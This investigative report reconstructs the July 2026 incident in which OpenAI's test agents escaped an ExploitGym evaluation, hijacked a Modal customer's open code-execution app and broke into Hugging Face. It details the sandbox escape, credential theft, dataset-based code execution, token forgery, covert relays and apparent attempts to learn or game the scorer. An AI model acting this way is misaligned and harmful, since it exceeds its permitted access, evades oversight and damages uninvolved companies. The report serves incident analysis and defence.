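# How OpenAI's escaped agents used a Modal Labs customer's application in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

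## The test, the cloud platform and the customer's application

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 9 and 13 July they worked partly from a web application that belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs, not to OpenAI or Hugging Face. The customer had put it online, where it compiled and ran code for anyone who sent it some. The agents sent it their own code, took it over and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic timeline of the attack, made this step public on 27 July. On 28 July Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed it to the news agency Reuters in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to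 his weblog the same day.

The attack involved many agents, though Bubna and much of the early press spoke of "the rogue agent". An agent here is one running copy of a language model, connected to tools such as a command line, that works through a long task without a person approving each step. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to examine the agents' transcripts, estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

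### What Modal provides, and what the customer built on it

Modal rents out computing power by running developers' programs on machines that many customers share. Each program runs in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes. The containers are separated by software that is meant to keep a problem in one from affecting the others. One of Modal's products, the Modal Sandbox, is a container meant for code that the customer did not write and has no reason to trust, such as a program produced by a language model.

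A customer makes a program available to outside users through an endpoint, a web address at which the program accepts requests. The program usually authenticates users by checking a password or secret key. An unauthenticated endpoint skips this check and serves anyone who finds the address. That is harmless enough for a weather forecast, but according to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had designed this application to "compile and execute code submitted by anyone on the internet", inside a Modal Sandbox.

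The agents obtained root, the account with full control of a system. Root inside a container can read every file there, install software and, unless a network rule blocks it, connect to other computers, but it does not control the machine that runs the container. To control that machine or enter another customer's container, the agents would have had to break through Modal's isolation, which would have been a platform compromise. Modal denies that its platform was compromised.

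The word "sandbox" is confusing in almost every account of the incident. OpenAI uses it for the isolated computers in which it ran the test, Modal for a product, and Hugging Face for the customer's application. Claims Journal (2026) wrote that the agent gained access to "an isolated testing environment known as a sandbox". This was the application on Modal, not OpenAI's test environment, from which the agents had escaped earlier.

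### CyberGym, and why it needs a machine that runs things

The customer's application was named CyberGym, which is also the name of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in June 2025. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. In the standard task, a model receives a written description of one bug and the program's source code from before the repair. It must then write an input that triggers the bug, known as a proof of concept. For a flaw in a video player, that could be a malformed video file.

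The benchmark grades a proof of concept by running it, because nobody can reliably judge one by reading it. The grader feeds the input to the program as it was before the repair and as it is after. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are checks that halt a program with an error report when it misuses memory. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The second condition matters because agents sometimes trigger a different bug from the one described, and a crash in the repaired version reveals this. Agents can submit attempts as they work, read the exit code and output, and try again.

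All this calls for a machine, separate from the agent, that holds the programs and runs what the agent submits. There are 3,014 builds, two versions of each of 1,507 programs. In the standard task, the agent must not have access to the repaired code, because comparing the two versions would reveal the bug. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, used 200 representative tasks because the full set was too expensive to run at every stage of development, and ran up to 32 at once on each machine. A cloud platform that can start an isolated container for each submission suits this work, and agents running elsewhere would reach it through an endpoint.

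The endpoint does not have to be publicly accessible. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberGym*, a government version of the same benchmark, puts the vulnerable and the repaired program in separate containers on a private network. The agent's container has no direct connection to either and can send input only to a go-between, which passes it on.

As the Berkeley researchers published it, CyberGym gives a visitor's input to a program that the operator has chosen, so it does not need to run code that the visitor supplies. The blogger Philipp Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, according to a correction Hugging Face made on 30 July, the customer's application exposed an endpoint that the original CyberGym does not provide. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security company Anzenna, describes the addition more exactly as a path for running arbitrary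 code. The customer may have wanted agents to be able to build complicated inputs on the server with a small program of their own, but that is a guess.

The customer's identity is also unclear. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's correction attributes the application to an unknown third party who had labelled it CyberGym. Anyone can set up a published benchmark, so the label is not evidence that the Berkeley team ran this copy.

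### ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, not CyberGym. ExploitGym is a newer and harder benchmark from May 2026 that shares several authors with CyberGym. A CyberGym task ends when the program crashes in the right way, whereas an ExploitGym task gives the model an input that already triggers the bug. The model must then turn that input into an attack that makes the program do something its owner never allowed.

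*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the triggering input, the source code, a description of the bug and the compiled program, but by default it does not get the repair. The program under attack runs on a separate target machine, which holds a flag, secret data that no legitimate request can retrieve. Handing in the flag proves that the model ran code with privileges it should not have had.

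A model passes only if it gets the flag by using the intended bug rather than an easier route, which a second AI agent checks by reading the record of the attempt. Models had two hours per task, and standard defences such as the random placement of data in memory were switched off. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the paper, solved 157 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

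Some of the remaining tasks may have no solution. A bug that crashes a program does not always allow an attacker to take control of it, and it can be hard to tell in advance which bugs do. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that, across many attempts, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. An agent with one of these tasks and a large thinking budget had plenty of time to look for another way to get a passing score.

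ExploitGym and CyberGym share material, which helps to explain why agents taking the ExploitGym test turned up at a service named after CyberGym. Most of ExploitGym's 520 ordinary-program tasks come from CyberGym's collection, and OpenAI's copy of the test used container images with CyberGym's name on them. But CyberGym's answers would have been little use to the agents, because they are inputs that trigger bugs, and ExploitGym provides those at the start. Only the repairs, which CyberGym's files also include, would have been new. This is more consistent with METR's view that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked than with the simpler explanation that they went to steal solutions.

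Two of the ExploitGym benchmark's authors work at OpenAI. However, the benchmark's maintainers had no part in deploying or operating OpenAI's environment for the test that went wrong, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

### The escape and the break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it ran them without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber work in its products. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers with safeguards. The other, an internal research model trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the attacking.

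The test environment had no direct internet connection. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network that fetched files from outside for them. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to make it fetch other things too, and from 8 July this gave them a way out of the test environment. They also used Artifactory as a message board to share tools and stolen credentials.

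On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day agents uploaded a data file designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their internal settings and secrets when they opened it. Agents also hid commands in a dataset's configuration and got the servers to run them. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

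Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose models were behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July.

### Where the Modal step falls

The agents took over the customer's application after they had found a way out of OpenAI's test environment and before they got into Hugging Face. From inside the test environment, they could reach the internet only by getting Artifactory or some other service to make a request for them. The application gave them a computer on the open internet that they fully controlled. They used it as a staging point outside their own network for storing tools, sending commands and launching further steps. They also used it as an outbound relay, so that requests came from there and not from their true source.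 At first the application had no private connection to Hugging Face's internal network, and the rigged datasets went in through the processing service that Hugging Face offers to its users.

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report unless the entry names another source.

- 8 July, 00:06: agents reach an outside website through Artifactory, which OpenAI had rebuilt two days earlier after their previous activity knocked it out.
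- 9 July, 08:30: agents run code in the customer's application for the first time. They have root there by 11:34. Hugging Face's logs, as Dubach reports them, contain a root command as early as 04:01.
- 9 July, 20:16: two agents have an interactive root shell in the application, so that they can type commands and read the results as they go.
- 11 July, 04:38: a Hugging Face server opens the rigged data file and gives up its settings. At 16:07 agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine.
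- 12 July, 09:50: agents use the application to scan a dataset in Hugging Face's internal storage. At 22:59 they enrol it in the company's private network.
- 13 July, 14:14: the last of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, by the summary that Schneier quotes.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
- 27 July: Hugging Face publishes its forensic timeline, and the Modal step becomes public.
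- 28 July: Bubna confirms that the agents used a Modal customer's unauthenticated endpoint.

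## What Modal said and did

Modal's public account consists of a few sentences that its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave to reporters in late July 2026 and a note of fewer than 200 words on its website. Neither includes logs, times or the customer's name.

Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) first reported Bubna's account that a customer had "published an unauthenticated endpoint" that let anyone run code in its sandboxes. Bubna gave the same sentence to Axios for *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, and Nolan (2026) quotes it in full in Fortune's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. The sentence was evidently a prepared statement, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence about what happened on Modal.

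The note is undated but was probably written on 29 July or later, because in it Modal describes Hugging Face's timeline as naming Modal. According to Reuters, the timeline did not name the provider when it came out. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had revised the timeline that day to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

### The platform and its isolation

Modal's main claim in the note is that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The platform here is the systems Modal uses to manage accounts and start customers' programs. To check the claim, an investigator would need records from the machines that run the containers. These could show, for example, whether a program from the customer's container had started running outside it or had connected to Modal's internal systems. Only Modal is likely to have these records, and it has not published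 them or said that an outside firm examined them.

The claim needs checking because the agents got past similar barriers elsewhere that month. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's August report, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine that ran their own test sandbox. On 11 July, an agent that controlled one Hugging Face worker gained root access to the machine it ran on. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container.

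There are also reasons to think that Modal is right. In a guide to sandbox products, Modal writes that it isolates customers' programs with virtual machines and gVisor. gVisor is software that itself handles most of the requests a container would otherwise make to the operating system, which makes flaws in the Linux kernel harder to reach from inside the container. The agents also had less to gain from an escape here, because the customer's container already gave them the internet connection they wanted. But these are arguments about what was likely, and they cannot replace a record of what happened on Modal's machines.

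Other organisations have repeated the claim, but none has published an independent check. Hugging Face's revised timeline, as quoted by Fortune, says that Modal's "infrastructure was not compromised in any way". Hugging Face probably took this statement from Modal. Bubna had used exactly those words to Axios the day before, and the logs that Hugging Face recovered from inside the customer's application would not normally cover the machine it ran on.

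OpenAI writes in its August report that the agents' access to the application did not compromise the underlying platform, and quotes Modal's denial in support. OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, which should contain commands and error messages from any attempt to break out of the container. It does not report searching them for such attempts, so its statement about isolation is hardly stronger than Modal's.

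Two outside groups worked on the investigation, but neither is known to have examined Modal's systems. OpenAI wrote in late July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its understanding of the incident, including the "impact to other third parties", but did not say that CrowdStrike had access to Modal's machines or records. METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises investigating how the models behaved.

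Modal also advertises that it has completed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The audit is some reason to trust Modal's general security practices, but it does not show what happened to one container in July.

### The customer's application and its open endpoint

Modal says the environment was a customer's own application, and nobody has disputed this. Modal can presumably tell from its account records who deployed it. Outsiders cannot check this directly without the customer's name, but OpenAI also says the application belonged to a customer.

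Modal has been less consistent about what was wrong with the application. Bubna told Axios that the customer's "code had a vulnerability that was exploited", and Reuters also reported that the agents had exploited vulnerable code. In the note, Modal mentions no vulnerability and describes only an application designed to run strangers' code. If that description is right, the agents could have run their first program without exploiting a flaw.

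Bubna may have meant only that the missing login was itself the vulnerability. Or the open endpoint may have let the agents run code with limited powers, and a separate flaw may then have given them root. OpenAI said that the endpoint required no authentication and that an agent "exploited the application to establish a root shell", which fits either reading. The application's source code would probably show which is right, but neither Modal nor the customer has published it. The answer affects how much a login would have helped and how much blame falls on a programming mistake rather than on a decision to leave the endpoint open.

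Modal's claim that the endpoint required no authentication has the best outside support of any in its account. While the application was online, anyone who knew its address could have tested this by sending it a program, and the agents in effect did. OpenAI's report also confirms it without relying on a quotation from Modal.

That confirmation took some weeks. When Reuters and Fortune asked OpenAI about Modal in July, the company referred them to an update that described agents using publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four services. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four. The August report matches Modal's description of an endpoint that had no login, but the earlier update did not, because it described agents logging in with exposed credentials.

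Modal adds in its note that customers can open a Sandbox to unauthenticated traffic but that this is "never the default". If so, the customer must have chosen the setting or written code that had the same effect. The note does not include the application's configuration, which would show how the customer opened it.

### The container and the other customers

According to the note, the agents' code ran inside the customer's container and "within Modal's standard sandbox isolation boundary". OpenAI also says that the root shell and the agents' code execution were inside the customer's container. This supports the note better than OpenAI's quotation about the platform does, because the transcripts record the commands the agents sent and the results that came back. The transcripts are good evidence that the agents worked inside the container, but weaker evidence that nothing got out of it.

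The claim also covers only where the agents' programs ran, not where their traffic went. From inside the container, the agents sent requests to other companies' services and later joined Hugging Face's private network. A barrier between Modal's customers can work perfectly and still allow this, because an ordinary outgoing connection does not cross it. Modal mentions the attack on Hugging Face only in its opening sentence, where it acknowledges that the agents used its infrastructure as a launchpad.

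Modal's last factual claim is that "no other customer workloads were affected". A workload is any program that a customer runs on the platform. The claim appears in the note but not in the statements by Bubna that Reuters, Axios and Fortune quote, and it has less outside support than Modal's other factual claims. Nolan reports that OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider effects on the providers involved or on other accounts with them. OpenAI did not name Modal there, and it was presumably relying on its own records of the agents. Those records could reveal an attack on another customer if an agent had described one, but they would not show what happened in that customer's container.

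This claim depends mostly on the one about isolation. If the isolation held, programs in neighbouring containers should have been safe. Otherwise, only someone with access to Modal's internal records could tell which customers the agents reached.

### The response

Modal answered reporters' questions, published the note and gave security@modal.com as an address for further questions. It declined to discuss the application's link to CyberGym, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

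The note also advises customers who put anything on the public internet to require authentication and use an IP allowlist, which admits connections only from approved network addresses. It recommends limiting outgoing connections to those the program needs and treating any code or input from users as untrusted. The customer in this case had arguably done the last of these already, since it ran visitors' code in a Modal Sandbox.

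All of this is advice to customers. In the note, Modal does not promise to change its own product, look for other open endpoints or warn the people who run them. OpenAI, by contrast, included planned changes to its own security and monitoring in its August report.

Modal does not appear to have published anything more about the incident by early December 2026, such as a fuller report, a public notice to customers or a new warning about open endpoints. It also does not appear to have changed the default settings for those endpoints. It may have written to customers privately.

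The company has continued to add security features. Modal's *Python SDK Release Notes* list changes to the software kit with which developers use the platform from the Python programming language. Several of the changes since July concern the weaknesses that the incident exposed:

- Version 1.5.5, of 28 August, lets customers retrieve a Sandbox's logs for a chosen period from within their own programs.
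- Version 1.6.0, of 28 September, lets them run a Sandbox as a full virtual machine. gVisor remains the default.
- Version 1.7.0, of 1 December, introduces a more detailed way to limit which addresses and domains a Sandbox can contact. It can also keep passwords and keys away from untrusted programs by adding them to requests only after these leave the Sandbox. Customers can now fetch audit logs, which record actions in their Modal accounts, by program as well.

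None of the entries mentions the incident, and some evidence suggests they were not a response to it. Modal began adding similar log functions for its other products on 23 July, before the Modal step became public. The December network controls replace simpler allowlists that Modal already offered. Customers also have to enable the new restrictions themselves, so an application like the one the agents found would not get them automatically. However, the release notes cover only the Python kit, so Modal could have changed its website or internal monitoring without recording it there.

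### What Modal has not said

Modal has not identified the customer, perhaps because it regards the name as confidential, as cloud companies often do. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, did not know who was responsible and said that developers use several versions of the benchmark. While the customer remains anonymous, outsiders cannot ask it for the application's code or its own logs, or ask why it left the endpoint open.

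It is also unclear when or how Modal learned of the intrusion. Bubna's statement, which begins "We're aware", shows only that the company knew by 28 July. Hugging Face could have told Modal, since it had traced the attack to the application by the time it published its timeline on 27 July. OpenAI could also have done so, but Fortune reports that in late July it was still writing that it "would notify service owners directly", which suggests that it had not yet contacted some of them. Modal might also have found out from its own monitoring or from a reporter.

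It is also unclear whether Modal noticed anything during the attack. The agents used the application over five days, and their scanning and relaying might have looked unusual to someone watching outgoing traffic. In its note, Modal mentions the monitoring tools it provides to customers but no monitoring of its own. OpenAI's account of how it discovered the incident includes no warning from Modal.

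Modal may not have kept a full record of what the agents did. According to the August release notes, the platform was then storing logs only from a Sandbox's entrypoint process, the program that starts when the Sandbox does, so commands that someone ran separately inside the Sandbox might not appear in those logs. Modal may still have recorded network connections, but it has not said whether it did or how long it keeps such records.

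Modal has not said how long the endpoint had been open before 9 July, when it closed, or whether the customer or Modal closed it. Bubna and the note both describe it in the past tense, so it was probably offline by then. While it was open, it would have run code for anyone who found the address, and outsiders other than the agents may have found it too.

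## What the logs recovered from the application show

Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the logs from the customer's application while stopping the attack, and used them to build the forensic timeline the company published on 27 July. The logs are the most detailed public evidence of what the agents did from inside the customer's container. Modal has published no records from the application.

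### Retrieving and reading the logs

In the passages that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face writes that it retrieved "some of the agent logs" during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", but does not explain how. The customer or Modal may have handed them over, or Hugging Face's staff may have retrieved them through the open endpoint.

The word "some" is a change from Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, in which the company described analysing "the full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face presumably meant only that it had analysed everything it had.

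Hugging Face matched the recovered actions to shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system, and to "evaluation submissions", presumably the programs that the agents sent to the application to compile and run. It then compared the actions with its own logs from the servers that process datasets and from its API, which other programs use to access its site. The evidence is strong where both sets of logs contain the same upload at the same time. But Hugging Face could make this comparison only for actions that touched its own systems, so it had no logs to compare for the takeover of the application on 9 July.

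Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed their scripts and stolen data, cut them into pieces and scrambled them with a secret key. They used a method called XOR, which combines each byte of the data with a byte of the key. Repeating the operation restores the original, so anyone with the key can read it. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis of the timeline for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that the agents had left their key scattered through their own logs. An ordinary text search had found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that Hugging Face could find after unscrambling the logs, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

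Hugging Face used AI for this work because there was too much to go through by hand. It first tried commercial models, which Hatagale identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The model worked out the scrambling method, decoded the hidden material and helped build a tool for reading the agents' activity. Hugging Face wrote that the analysis took hours instead of days with AI.

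A language model can misread evidence, but decoding is fairly easy to check because only the right key produces a readable script. Hugging Face's sorting of the results, such as separating real damage from decoys, is harder to check, and outsiders would need the raw logs to repeat it. Hugging Face's public replay page, an animated version of the timeline, shows representative commands with credentials and computer names removed or replaced.

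The material was also confusing. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security managers, writes for the training organisation SANS that the events were "polluted with agent monologues". They also contained benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence on a computer. Hugging Face could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Some entries in the reconstruction may therefore be less malicious than they look.

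### The number of actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The passages Schneier quotes give these figures, as does the earlier version of the timeline that skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The replay page gives the exact number of actions as 17,613.

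Noze takes the daily counts from the timeline, and they add up to exactly that total:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity, as noze summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment; setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Low-volume reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials and source code |
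| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 44 per cent of the actions took place on 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face, at an average of one every 11 seconds over the whole day. A person could not have kept up that pace by hand, but an ordinary automated script could have.

The total number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Hugging Face writes, in a passage that skybrian copies, that most actions "went nowhere" and that the agents tested many paths that failed and often returned to earlier ones. According to Hatagale, 56 actions, or about 0.3 per cent, took data out. It is also unclear what Hugging Face counted as one action. A single submission can contain a script with dozens of steps, so another investigator could reach quite a different total from the same logs.

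The recovered logs may not start and end when the attack did. The agents had reached an outside website on 8 July, before the earliest entry. Logs from the customer's application could not have captured the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment, and Hugging Face cites OpenAI's own account for that part. noze writes that the last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access. The final entry may only mark when Hugging Face copied the logs.

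### How the agents took over the application

The first recovered command that ran as root in the application is from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, about an hour and a half after the earliest entry. Noze and Dubach both take this time from the timeline. OpenAI says its agents first ran code in the application four and a half hours later. The command checked which account it was running under and which file systems were attached to the container, as intruders typically do first. Before that, the agents may have been finding out what the application would accept.

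Hatagale describes two ways in which the agents got root, and each depended on a different flaw.

The application accepted, compiled and ran C programs. The agents' code ran as root, with full privileges, when it should have run under an account with few privileges.

**The application treated a descriptive field as part of a command.** Each submission included information about itself, such as the location of its source file. The application inserted this text into a command without checking that it was only a location. Command interpreters treat certain punctuation marks as the end of one instruction and the start of the next, so an attacker can add their own instruction after a file name. This is called command injection.

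These details help clarify whether the application had a vulnerability or was merely open to everyone, which Modal left unclear. The command injection was a programming mistake, which fits Bubna's statement that the customer's code had a vulnerability. But even if the customer had fixed it, the agents could still have got root by submitting a program.

The evidence that the agents got root is stronger than the evidence about why the application allowed this. Commands and their output can show which account was in use, but an investigator would need the application's source code to confirm how it handled a submission, and the customer has not published that code.

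The logs also modestly support Modal's claim that its isolation held. Hatagale and noze both describe how the agents got from a container at Hugging Face to the machine running it, but neither mentions an attempt to do the same at Modal. Such an attempt would probably have left commands in the application's logs. The support is limited because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and both writers were summarising a long document.

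### What the agents used it for

In the passages Schneier quotes, Hugging Face calls the application a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign" (egress is outbound traffic).

The agents used the application to prepare instructions for the Hugging Face servers they had taken over and to read the replies. They passed these messages through ordinary public services rather than having every server report to the application at a fixed address. According to noze, the main one was a service that developers use to inspect web requests, where the agents created more than a hundred single-use addresses. They also used text-sharing sites, file-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face. Each message carried a label for its type, a sequence number and a checksum to show whether any of it had been lost or altered. The agents could therefore send the same message through any of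 these services and switch when Hugging Face blocked one.

The agents used the application as a staging point, but it may not have kept their tools for long. In the text that skybrian copies, Hugging Face writes that each short-lived "code evaluation environment" started from scratch and that the agents rebuilt their tools each time. This probably refers to the customer's application, which may have started a new container for each submission or group of submissions. Hatagale writes that the agents left a small program on a text-sharing site and downloaded it into each new environment to set up their tools again. If so, deleting one container would not have removed the agents, because they could send another submission and start over.

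OpenAI lists several uses of the application as an outbound relay. The relay hid where the requests came from, which may be one reason Hugging Face still did not know on 16 July whose models were responsible, even though it had more than 17,000 recorded events.

On 12 July the agents also began using the application to get into Hugging Face's private network. They used a stolen key to connect it to the company's VPN, which gives approved computers access to internal systems over the internet. Noze writes that they reached 181 devices through this connection, but Hatagale gives 181 as the number of times they enrolled a computer in the VPN. Hatagale's reading seems more likely because, by his account, the VPN program kept its identity only in memory, so each new container would have had to enrol again. The figure is therefore not a reliable count of the Hugging Face computers the agents broke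 into.

### How the agents got in without a network path

Before it joined the VPN, the application had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, so it could not connect to the servers that process datasets. But it only needed to reach Hugging Face's public website, which any computer on the internet can do.

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and its servers open the files automatically so that visitors can preview and search them. The agents could therefore give these servers something to read without ever connecting to them. Hatagale breaks the method down into a loop:

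1. The agents upload a dataset with rigged settings.
2. A Hugging Face production server starts to process it, as it would any other dataset.
3. The settings make the server read one of its own files or run the agents' code.
4. The result goes into a dataset that the agents control.
5. Hugging Face's public API makes that dataset available.
6. The agents read the result from the application and use it to prepare the next upload.

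The agents began with a method that only read files. A dataset in HDF5, a format scientists often use for large collections of numbers, can refer to data stored in another file. The agents referred to files on the server, and the server loaded them as if they were rows of data. This gave the agents the source code of the program that processed datasets and its settings, including passwords and keys.

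The agents had earlier tried to make the server request credentials from an internal address of its cloud provider. Hugging Face's software rejected the request because the address was not on its list of permitted web addresses. The list did not apply to files on the server's own disk, so it did not block the HDF5 method.

The agents then found a way to run code. Some dataset settings can contain templates, pieces of text with blanks for a program to fill in. Hugging Face's software ran the contents of one such blank as an instruction. The source code the agents had already taken may have helped them find this flaw.

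According to OpenAI, an agent later automated the exchange by installing a script on the hijacked servers. The script checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded their output to the same dataset. The servers initiated all these connections, so a firewall that blocked incoming connections from the application would not have stopped them.

The evidence for this route is better than for anything else in the timeline. The uploads should appear in both the application's logs and Hugging Face's, and OpenAI describes the same method from its own records. During the attack, an outside security company, HiddenLayer, also found two public repositories where the agents had left material to pick up later. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* catalogues 547 files and other objects. The company was able to download 510 of them, including tools,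 command output and stolen files. These confirm that the agents passed results through public storage, though they do not confirm every step of the loop.

### What the logs leave out

The agents had other ways to reach the internet, so the application's logs may not show everything they did online. On 12 July, for example, an agent used the application to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account. That evening, according to OpenAI, an agent fetched the same file through Artifactory. Hugging Face's servers may have recorded both downloads, but only the first went through the application.

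Much more material came to light in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the agents stored fragments of code in the links of a public link-shortening service. Each link also contained the address of the next, and the researchers followed these chains to reassemble more than 80,000 payloads, mostly scripts that the agents had tried to run. Hugging Face told them that the payloads duplicated material from its own investigation, but that it had not known about this list of links.

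If Hugging Face is right, the discovery adds little to what it knew about the agents' methods. It could still affect the count, because an agent that sends the same script twice by different routes has made two attempts. The 80,000 payloads are not directly comparable with the 17,613 actions, but they are a good reason to treat Hugging Face's total as a minimum.

Records from the application may also be missing or altered. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the scrambled material. The agents had root access to the computer that produced the logs, so they could have deleted or changed entries. Swarm traces found that they tried to remove evidence of their work elsewhere. There is no public sign that they tampered with these logs, but tampering would be hard to detect in the record for 9 and 10 July, which contains 4,914 actions. The agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's production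 systems on those days, so Hugging Face would have had few entries of its own for comparison.

The logs are also weak evidence of how many agents were involved, because many agents could send commands through the same application and a command does not normally identify the agent that wrote it. Hugging Face refers to "the agent" throughout its summary, whereas METR counted about 700 from OpenAI's transcripts and the message board. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but the companies recognised the link to OpenAI only after OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials on 20 July.

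The agents' reasons are even harder to recover from a list of commands. Hugging Face infers that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing solutions. The agents did open five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, but they might have opened the same files to learn how the scorer worked, which METR considers the main motive. The monologues that Lee mentions may contain some of the agents' own explanations, but only what they happened to write in scripts and messages. The fuller record of their reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

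## What OpenAI's records and the agents' transcripts show

OpenAI had two records of the attack that nobody outside the company could have collected. One was the agents' transcripts, which contain their commands, the results and the reasoning they wrote in between. The other was the message board inside Artifactory. OpenAI used both for its technical report of 26 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, who had seen much of the same material, published their own report the same day. Both reports concentrate on the wider attack and cover the application on Modal in a few short passages.

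### OpenAI's account of the application

OpenAI mentions the application in its narrative of the break-in, in a summary of what each model did, in a passage on other companies and in a table of key events. Its chapters on lessons and planned changes do not mention Modal.

OpenAI attributes the takeover to one agent running the internal research model. It also lists what the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did in the attack, and nothing on that list involves the application. It then gives four ways in which it saw agents use the customer's container as an outbound relay:

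- They sent requests to other companies' APIs, using credentials that were already exposed in public.
- They forwarded requests through short-lived tunnels, temporary connections that carry traffic from one computer to another.
- They sent results back through text-sharing sites and webhooks, which are web addresses that receive whatever a program sends them.
- They published results in public repositories on Hugging Face, and shared tools or data with agents in other runs of the test.

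The public sites were useful because an agent inside OpenAI's test environment could fetch a public page through Artifactory and so collect a result the application had left on that page.

The "one agent" is probably only the first to get in. According to the table of key events, two agents opened the interactive root shell on the evening of 9 July. The shell was an advance, according to the same table, because when agents first had root that morning, they had to make a new submission for every command.

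According to the same table, at 03:32 on 9 July agents shared a CyberGym API key and a "full exploitation recipe" for the application on the message board. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. But OpenAI writes in the same report that the endpoint required no authentication, and it does not explain what the key was for. The application may have accepted submissions from anyone but required the key for certain other functions, such as retrieving stored results. The key might also explain why OpenAI said in its July update that the agents used exposed credentials at all four outside services.

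The same entry casts doubt on OpenAI's times for the takeover. If the agents had a complete recipe at 03:32, they would probably not have waited until 08:30 to run their first code in the application. The recipe fits better with Hugging Face's logs, which contain a root command from 04:01. OpenAI calls the root access at 11:34 the "first confirmed" instance, so its times may mark the earliest actions it could verify.

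### What the agents took through the application

OpenAI's records are most specific about 12 July, when the agents used the application to take data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's internal storage service accepts requests that carry a valid token, a short piece of text that states what the holder may read. A digital signature on the token is supposed to prove that Hugging Face issued it. The agents had stolen the material used to make these signatures, so they could create their own tokens.

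At 09:50 the agents confirmed that a forged token worked and started the dataset scan from the application. Some hours later, an agent working from the application used a forged token to download the private CyberGym file. At 17:28 the agents downloaded the file again, this time through Artifactory, to put a copy in OpenAI's environment, presumably because the agents trying to read it were running there.

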